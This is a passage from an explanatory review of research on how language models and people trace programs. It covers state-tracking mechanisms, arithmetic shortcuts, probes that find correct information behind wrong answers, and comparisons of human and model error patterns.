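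This still fits the definition of an internal model. The network combines shuffles by the task's own rule, arrives at the current state, and uses it to answer. The definition doesn't require the network to go through the states in sequence. The parity network is more of a mixture, since it adds a shortcut to the tree, and Li, Guo and Andreas suspect that the rest of its calculation is brittle and may depend partly on memorised cases. Finding the first wrong step is the usual way to diagnose a written trace, but it may not work for an answer without written steps, because the network may have calculated several stretches of the program in parallel.

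It makes sense for a network to learn something like a tree, because each layer works on all the tokens at once, but a calculation that needs another's result has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. According to the theory summarised in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), a task is hard for these networks when its updates can't be done in parallel.

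This limit is more serious for some tasks than others. With three objects, a fixed number of layers is enough for any length, because the network only has to track parity and a count that restarts after every three. With five objects, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, the number of layers has to grow, but only with the logarithm of the length. If every layer doubled the length of the blocks, 12 layers could cover 4,096 shuffles. The networks failed on much shorter sequences, around the length of those they were trained on, so the number of layers probably didn't cause the failures.

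*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides such tasks into four levels, which correspond to kinds of assignment in a program:

1. A variable gets its value once and keeps it.
2. A variable can get a new value.
3. A variable's new value can depend on its old one.
4. Any tracking of a finite number of states is allowed.

Shuffling three objects belongs to the third level and shuffling five to the fourth. In theory, certain transformers (the type of network behind most language models) can solve tasks at the third level. But none of the pretrained models in the study's long tests, including closed frontier models, did so robustly. Evidently, a network can be capable of representing a method without having learned it well enough to use on long inputs.

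Recurrent networks have an advantage here because they pass a compact state from one token to the next. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the shuffling task into code that sometimes prints its variables in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*. Recurrent networks capable of tracking state did well, while transformers failed. Written reasoning gives a transformer a similar advantage, so a transformer that fails without it may be unable to do enough steps in sequence, even if it has learned every rule.

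### Predicting new errors from the mechanism

The shuffling networks were trained for a single task. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied general models, mainly CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. The models read a description of the contents of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then completed a sentence about what was in one box.

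CodeLlama didn't keep a running record of all the boxes. At the end of the text, probes for the location of every object were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text. Probes for whether an object was in the queried box were right almost 90% of the time, where chance is about 50%. The model seems to gather the relevant information once it reaches the question.

The model's method for removing objects was stranger. Probes found a "removed" tag both at the object's name and at the box number. Erasing the tag at the object's name made the object reappear in the answer, but erasing it at the box number had no effect, even though the probes read it more accurately there. So the model used a tag that marked the object as removed but did not record which box it was removed from.

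The standard test can't reveal this faulty rule, because each object appears in only one box. So the researchers wrote 300 examples for each of three new situations where the rule should cause mistakes. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that it isn't in | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
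| The text removes a peach and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The pills are the fairest test, because an instruction to remove a hat from the wrong box is confusing and some people might assume that the hat should be removed anyway. For CodeLlama, erasing the tag corrected 73% of the mistakes about pills, which is strong evidence that the tag caused them. The larger model's 1% on the last test counts against the idea that it relies on the same rule, at least without something to correct it.

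Here the researchers found the mechanism first and then the errors, which is a harder test than finding a mechanism to fit known errors. CodeLlama used a simpler rule that gave the same answers on the original boxes, so high accuracy there would have wrongly suggested that it tracked where everything was.

### Do arithmetic errors fall where shortcuts fail?

Calculation mistakes made up nearly half of the failures in the catalogue of tracing errors. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do short arithmetic problems in a single step. They found that Llama3-8B solves "226 − 68 =" using many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, and they saw no sign of column subtraction. One neuron became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range slightly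 more likely. Enough of these small effects combined to favour 158.

The neurons contribute to the answers. Switching off all the neurons that followed one pattern lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy by an average of 29 points on sums that fit the pattern, and by less on sums that didn't.

It's much less clear that the errors fall where these shortcuts misfire. The researchers compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, although the researchers had expected that they might have too few. The neurons did push slightly less towards the correct answer when the model was wrong. That is weak evidence, because any wrong answer means the correct one got too little support compared with its rivals. It also doesn't predict which sums will fail or what the wrong answers will be.

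Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose a shortcut that gives more precise predictions, in which models look only one column ahead when they add. Language models write numbers from left to right, but carries move from right to left. The 4 in 147 + 255 = 402 depends on 7 + 5 carrying into the middle column, which then carries into the first. A model looking only one column ahead would use only 4 + 5 = 9, which carries only if it receives a carry from the right, so the model would have to guess between 3 and 4.

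Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. But they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. With random digits, the sum is 9 about one time in ten, so the rule should be right only about 95% of the time. Three of the four scores were above 97%, so the models probably did a little better than the rule.

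The better evidence comes from five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carrying. The models had trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the middle digits add up to 9, such as 246 + 155 and 256 + 142, but not in the other three. Probe results were consistent with this. While the models were writing the first digit, probes could read the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, and the middle digit much more often. A mistake of this kind is good evidence of a faulty method of addition, but very weak evidence about whether a model can follow the program in which the addition appears.

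### Correct information behind wrong answers

A network can contain the right answer and still give a wrong one. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list of names and their tasks, some distracting text, and a question about one of the names. In an earlier experiment of this kind, a probe found the correct task in 73% of the cases that gpt-oss-20B got wrong.

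They followed Pythia-1.4B through its training, using lists of six pairs. Early on, the model got 330 of 400 questions wrong, and a probe found the right task in 75 of those, little better than guessing. By the end, the model got 272 wrong, and the probe found the right task in 225 of them. Training made the correct information much easier to read, but the answers did not improve as much.

The researchers then pushed the fully trained model's activity towards the answer the probe had found. This fixed 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size fixed 21. Accuracy over all questions rose from 32% to 75%. So the later layers could act on the information when it was strong enough, although this doesn't show that the model normally uses it in the same form.

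A network can keep the information about which option is correct all the way to its final scores and still answer wrongly. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple example. Suppose a network always gives option A a score of 0, and gives option B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. It will always answer A, so it will be wrong whenever B is right, but anyone who sees the scores can tell which option is correct. When the researchers compared probes of Pythia-1.4B's last internal state with probes of its final scores, they found no clear difference on the errors of the fully trained model.

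This weakens a common argument from failure, because a wrong value for `total` doesn't show that the network has no representation of the right one. But the definition of an internal model also requires the network to use what it represents, and an unused value doesn't meet that requirement on that occasion. The error is therefore evidence that the network lacks a working model of the task, but much weaker evidence that it lacks the parts of one.

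Asking a model what it knows isn't a reliable way to find out. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information it uses, and the information it can draw on to judge itself. He cites a 2025 study in which probes distinguished one model's right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. The model's own judgement scored 0.74.

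### How much can models work out without writing?

Recent models can do a fair amount of work before they write anything. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, could solve half of the maths problems that take a person 3.5 minutes, and that this time was doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact figure.

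Meaningless text can also improve a model's answers. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Opus 4.5's score on a set of competition problems rose from 45% to 51% when a string of numbers such as "1 2 3" came before its answer. The numbers contain nothing useful, so the gain must come from extra calculation inside the network. They give the network more room for parallel work, but they don't allow a longer chain of dependent steps because they don't add layers.

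This ability is hard to measure because many models write out their reasoning even when told not to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that the researchers requested with answers that they forced by writing the start of the reply themselves and stopping the model a few words later. When asked for only the final answer, Qwen4-Max wrote a long reply to 79% of the competition problems, even with its reasoning mode off. Written reasoning seemed to raise its accuracy by only 2.7 points over the requested answers, but it raised accuracy by 16.0 points over the forced answers.

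A tracing test that only asks for a direct answer may therefore still be testing written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's tracing scores at its minimal reasoning setting may also reflect written reasoning, because that setting reduces written work but doesn't guarantee that the model did the tracing silently.

Conversely, a model may write steps that it doesn't need. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether answers depended on individual steps. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary on grade-school maths and on judging whether reviews were positive. For o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks. Answers that follow long traces probably depend more on the written steps than answers to these easy tasks do. Still, the first wrong line is more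 likely to be where the answer went wrong in a trace by o4-mini than in one by a general-purpose model, which may not have relied on that line.

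## Do people make the same mistakes when they trace programs and infer rules?

If competent programmers make the same tracing mistakes as language models, those mistakes alone can't show that the models lack an internal model of the task. Human errors are also easier to explain, because psychologists have spent decades working out which of them come from limited memory and which from faulty rules.

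### How people keep track of variables

In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) ran four experiments on how tracing depends on working memory, which holds information for a short time while a person uses it. For each experiment, they recruited 15 people online, checked that each person could trace simple Python, and told them not to use pen and paper.

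The first experiment tested memory alone. Participants saw ten pairs such as `x = 4` for two seconds each and then had to give all ten values in a random order. On average, they remembered 6.5 values when the variables were letters and 7.2 when they were nouns, a difference that could be due to chance. Five of the 15 participants averaged at least nine out of ten, so the test was too short to show how much the best of them could remember.

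The second experiment added arithmetic. Participants saw a program one line at a time:

```
x = 3 + 4
t = x - 1
b = t + x
z = x - b
```

Participants typed in the value of each new variable, after which the line disappeared. This went on for 11 lines or until the first mistake, and on average people got to about line 8. Crichton and colleagues classed 53 of the 101 mistakes as substitutions, meaning that mixing up two variables would have produced the participant's answer, and the other 48 as calculation errors. Substitutions tended to come later (the median was line 7, against line 3.5 for calculation errors), as one would expect if they happen when people have a lot to remember.

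The number of substitutions is probably too high, though. After the first three lines, `x` is 7, `t` is 6 and `b` is 13, so `x - b` is −6. Someone who answers −7 may have subtracted badly, but the answer counts as a substitution because `t - b` is −7. With more variables, swapping one for another can produce more of the possible wrong answers, so substitutions would seem to become more common later in the program even if people made only arithmetic errors. A 1990 experiment in which people squared two-digit numbers by a memorised method also found mostly substitutions, but it classified errors in much the same way.

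In the third experiment, participants could look at any line of the program, but each line stayed blurred until they pointed at it with the mouse. In 45% of trials they started at the top. In the other 55% they started at the last line and worked backwards, looking up the variables each line needed. Most people mainly used one method. Those who worked backwards returned to each line 1.37 more times on average, which the researchers take as a sign of forgetting. In the last experiment, where the programs consisted of functions, people again split roughly evenly between the two methods, but the difference in rereading disappeared.

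People who work backwards don't go through the program's states in order, and they may never work out a variable that the output doesn't need. A network that skips intermediate states is therefore doing something people also do, but a person can go back and work out a skipped value when asked.

### What beginners misunderstand

Beginners also make mistakes that have little to do with memory. For *On Students' Ability to Resolve their own Tracing Errors through Code Execution*, Hassan and Zilles (2022) listened to students think aloud as they traced short Python programs, and analysed the ten interviews that contained relevant errors. Some students thought that `insert` replaces an item in a list, when in fact it pushes the later items along. Others thought that a function carries on after `return`. One of them traced this program, shown here with clearer names:

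```
def add_item(items, new):
    for pos in range(len(items)):
        if new < items[pos]:
            items.insert(pos, new)
            return items
    return items

numbers = [2, 6, 7, 9, 10]
print(add_item(numbers, 7))
```

The function inserts a 7 before the 9 and stops, so the answer is [2, 6, 7, 7, 9, 10]. The student answered [2, 6, 7, 7, 9, 7, 10], with another 7 before the 10. Hassan and Zilles attribute the extra 7 to the student's belief that `return` does nothing, but that belief alone would produce a different answer. The next pass of the loop would look at position 4, which now holds the 9 that the first insertion pushed along, and the result would be [2, 6, 7, 7, 7, 9, 10]. The student must also have missed that the 9 had moved. A researcher who compared the student's answer only with the one the faulty rule produces would have found no match, even though the student probably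 believed the rule.

Students can also keep a faulty rule after running the code. None of those who reached the correct output despite a misunderstanding corrected that misunderstanding afterward. Getting the output wrong didn't always help either. Among students who believed that functions continue after `return`, all those who saw only the correct output blamed something else, such as the way `elif` works. Some of those who could step through the program line by line found the real cause.

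Writing down the state helps beginners, much as written reasoning helps models. In *An Explicit Strategy to Scaffold Novice Program Tracing*, Xie, Nelson and Ko (2018) spent about five minutes teaching 13 students to trace Java line by line and keep a table of variables on paper, crossing out each old value. Another 11 students used their own methods. The first group averaged 30.0 points out of 36 and the second 24.6. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had helped the first group apply the method to the first of the six problems. That group also learned the table and line-by-line tracing together, so the study can't separate their effects.

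### Working out a child's rule from wrong answers

In the 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton diagnosed children's consistent errors in subtraction. They treated a child's wrong answers as the output of a correct procedure with a "bug" in it, and looked for the bug that would produce the same answers. Two common bugs are taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column and borrowing ten without reducing the next column.

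| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller from larger | Borrows without reducing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 64 − 28 | 36 | 44 | 46 |
| 78 − 35 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

A teacher who only counts right answers would give both children one out of three. Only the children's answers to the second problem distinguish the two bugs. The diagnosis depends on the child using the same rule several times.

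### Faulty rules in people and reasoning models

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to thousands of errors on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The human answers came from an existing dataset of more than 1,700 participants. The machine answers came from Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort.

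For every puzzle, the researchers had a short program that carries out the correct rule. They showed a Gemini model this program and one wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would give that answer. They made 15 requests per error, with a limit of two, four or eight changed lines. They ran each altered program and kept it only if it reproduced the wrong answer, allowing a couple of mismatched cells in larger grids.

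In one puzzle, the correct rule colours the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red. That rule works for the first two examples but not the third. It is also simpler, because it doesn't require comparing the shapes.

All three characteristics of this error were common in people and in models. The programs that reproduced errors were shorter than the correct ones, even after the researchers allowed for the method's tendency to shorten programs. Many fit only some of the examples. The most common kind of error was using the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity.

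| | People | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-OSS-120B, high | GPT-OSS-120B, medium | GPT-OSS-120B, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved per attempt | 60% | 81% | 72% | 51% | 25% |
| Errors that a program reproduced | 53% | 52% | 54% | 59% | 63% |
| Extra shortening of the rule | 14% | 12% | 19% | 23% | 29% |
| Wrong feature, as a share of reproduced errors | 45% | 64% | 62% | 49% | 43% |

The last two rows cover more puzzles for people than for models, so they allow only a rough comparison. On a second set of puzzles that only people attempted, the method reproduced fewer errors, which brought the human total down to 49%.

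GPT-OSS-120B simplified more when it had less room to reason. LeGris and colleagues plausibly suggest that both people and models settle for a rule that seems good enough instead of searching for one that fits every example. People's partial rules fitted the first examples more often than the last, which makes sense if people form a rule early and check it against only part of the evidence. However, puzzle designers may put the simplest examples first, which could also explain the pattern. Only one of the four model settings showed the same preference for early examples.

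### How alike are the errors?

People and models often had difficulty with different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, human success rates correlated with those of each model setting at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the model settings correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. The format may explain part of this gap, because people coloured in a grid on a screen while the models wrote it out as rows of digits.

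Human and machine errors also differed in their details. The researchers trained classifiers to tell them apart by comparing each faulty program with the correct one. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance, so given one human error and one machine error on the same puzzle, they would identify the machine's about two times in three. The faulty programs for the models' errors were more likely to contain added arithmetic (10% to 16% of errors, compared with about 5% for people). People more often left out a single drawing or colouring step.

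For the two settings that solved more puzzles than people did, the scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.63, which isn't reliably better than chance. These settings also made fewer mistakes, so a real difference would have been harder to detect. On the 56 puzzles used for this test, they had 112 and 128 usable errors, while the weaker settings had 221 and 206. The lower scores therefore don't establish that models fail in a more human way as they improve.

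The comparison also leaves out almost all slips. The researchers removed answers that were wrong in only one or two cells of a larger grid, since these were often misplaced clicks. They also removed blank grids and copies of the examples. That is reasonable in a study of faulty rules, but it means we can't tell from the results whether people and models slip in similar ways. About half of the remaining errors have no matching program. Some of these may follow a rule more complicated than the correct one, which the method would tend to miss because it can replace lines but not add any.

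Several different rules can give the same answer, so a program that reproduces a wrong answer may not be the rule the solver used. When the researchers planted 148 errors and let the method change three lines, it found a matching program for nearly all of them, but it recovered the exact program they had planted only about two thirds of the time. Brown and Burton could reduce this ambiguity by setting another subtraction problem, but nearly all the ARC puzzles have only one test grid, so a solver uses the faulty rule once. Gemini also saw the wrong answer before it proposed a rule. Giving the same person or model a second grid and checking whether the faulty program predicts the answer would be a much stronger test.

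### Which tracing errors do people and models share?

No published study seems to have given people and models the same tracing problems and compared their wrong answers. The nearest is *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* by Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), which used Java snippets that people often misread, such as `R = 3 + V1++`, where `R` gets 3 plus the value of `V1` before it goes up by one. The study recorded the brain activity of 24 programmers as they worked out what each snippet does, and measured how unlikely the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rated each token. In the confusing snippets, people's brain responses tended to be stronger at the places the model rated less likely. The correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.05 in clear versions of the same code.

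The model never had to trace a program, so it might have found `V1++` surprising and still given the right value. Unusual code is likely to surprise any reader who has mostly seen ordinary code. The result suggests that people and models may have trouble with similar code, but not that they make the same mistakes.

Separate studies suggest that people and language models make some of the same mistakes. Mixing up variables may account for about half of people's errors in straight-line programs, and models make a fairly similar error. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested small open models on text with several competing variables. When the models erred, they gave another variable's value 65% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the distance between the correct value and the question. At the longest distance, repeating the correct value every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's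 score from 0 to 399 out of 400. This resembles the way a table on paper helps a student keep track of values, although repeating the answer close to the question leaves the model little to do except copy it.

People and models also give outdated values, such as saying that `total` is 3 after the program has changed it to 6. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 items and asked for the latest value of each. As the number of updates grew from 3 to 400 per item, accuracy kept falling, and most wrong answers were earlier values of the same item. The largest models declined least. Wang and Sun contrast this with experiments in which people's recall stops getting worse after a certain amount of interference. They describe the task as simple for people, but this is true only if people can look back at the list, because someone who can remember about seven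 pairs couldn't keep track of 46 items from memory.

People and models also both apply faulty rules about programming languages. Claude 4 Sonnet's mistake with `range(-11, 0, -1)` may have been a slip, but if it came from a faulty rule, a beginner might believe the same rule. Arithmetic errors are common in both groups, but that doesn't show that people and models calculate in the same way.

Errors caused by tokenization have no human equivalent. People misread strings too, but not because the end of one separator and the start of the next have merged into a single token. Miscounting lines also seems more typical of models. In *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about short programs that GPT-3.5 had written. GPT-3.5 identified the last line of a loop only 40% of the time, while students in other studies got more than 70% on comparable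 questions. Both models did better than students at tracing. GPT-4 gave the right sequence of values for a variable 70% of the time and GPT-3.5 55%, compared with 30% to 50% for students on similar questions. These are old models, and the students answered questions about different programs, which they had written themselves.

*Slot Machines* (2026) reports another weakness that people don't seem to share. Many models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, regularly misunderstood sentences that required them to attach information about two entities to the same word. The researchers call this task trivial for a human. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, so the weakness may be limited to particular models.

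### Errors in writing code

Researchers have directly compared the mistakes that models and people make when writing programs. In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), medallists from programming contests examined 125 failed solutions by o3-mini and 125 by people with a similar contest rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in the logic of the implementation. Only the human solutions had mistakes in setting up variables or in the format of the input and output.

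Since both groups had 125 failures, these figures show the mix of errors, not how often each group fails. People could run their programs before submitting them, but o3-mini couldn't. It had 45 more solutions than people did that failed on the sample inputs printed with the problem. Some people presumably found and fixed a wrong algorithm by testing, so the gap of 34 may be too large. Testing can't explain why people made more implementation errors, because it should have reduced those too.

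*From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between the success rates of AI models and students on a small set of programming exam problems, far above the figures for ARC. Exam problems usually range from very easy to very hard, so two groups' success rates can correlate strongly even if the groups fail for different reasons. Such a correlation is therefore weak evidence that AI models and students make the same kinds of mistakes.

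### Giving people and models the same test

Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which unequal test conditions seem to have led to the wrong conclusion. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

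Instructions matter for tracing as well. *CoCoNUT* (2025) examined 90 attempts by nine models to trace program calls. In 20% of them, the models had trouble with things like `else`, which marks the start of a block but doesn't run as a step of its own. A person who didn't know this convention might well make the same mistake, so it would be hard to call it a failure to understand the program.

Practice and selection can also give people an advantage over models. Crichton and colleagues required participants to pass a test and complete a sample trial, and excluded several who then did very badly. A fair comparison would apply the same entry test to the models, or include the people who failed it.

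Memory is the hardest condition to match. In the experiment where each line disappears, a model whose earlier answers stay in the text can reread `x = 7`, which is like giving a person paper. If the researcher deletes those answers, the model retains nothing, because only the text passes from one cycle to the next. People fall between these extremes because their memories fade and get mixed up. The experiment with blurred lines is easier to adapt because the program stays available, but a person without paper can still think for several minutes, while a model that answers at once gets only one pass through its layers for each token. A useful study would test people and models with and without notes and report all four results.

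The same demand can also be harder for models than for people. Millière and Rathkopf discuss letter puzzles on which models did worse once researchers scrambled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models couldn't reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without tools. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the scrambled alphabet, so this hardly slows them down.

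### What would similar errors prove?

A model can make a human mistake without sharing the human's misunderstanding. Yeltekin asked models to answer Python questions as a student with a particular misconception would. Claude Opus 5 chose the student's wrong answer 97% of the time, although it got every question right when asked normally. Qwen3-coder 30B did so only 45% of the time, because it tended to start from the misconception and then solve the problem correctly. Nobody asked the models in the tracing studies to imitate students, but their training text includes many human mistakes, so a model could reproduce a common one without having the belief behind it.

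The errors that people and reasoning models share on ARC have a similar problem, because any system that tries simple rules first and stops early will produce rules that are too simple and fit only some of the examples. The shared errors are good evidence that both stop searching too soon, but very little evidence of how either searches.

Different errors don't prove that the processes differ either. A person and a model might both apply Python's rules correctly, but the person might forget `b` while the model misreads a string. Even a real difference in method doesn't show that the model lacks competence, which depends on whether its method works on new cases. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model must work as people do to be competent. They argue that a model with a general method of addition can add, even if no person would do it that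 way.

We would learn more if the same change affected people and models in the same way. Taking notes should prevent many of the errors people make by mixing up variables, but it shouldn't help a student who thinks that functions continue after `return`, because that student will write down the wrong values. A researcher could give people and models programs with more variables, then let them take notes, and see which errors disappear. If a model stopped mixing up variables but still applied faulty rules, that would be good evidence that its rules for the language are separate from its ability to hold values, as they seem to be in people, even if models and people work very differently inside.
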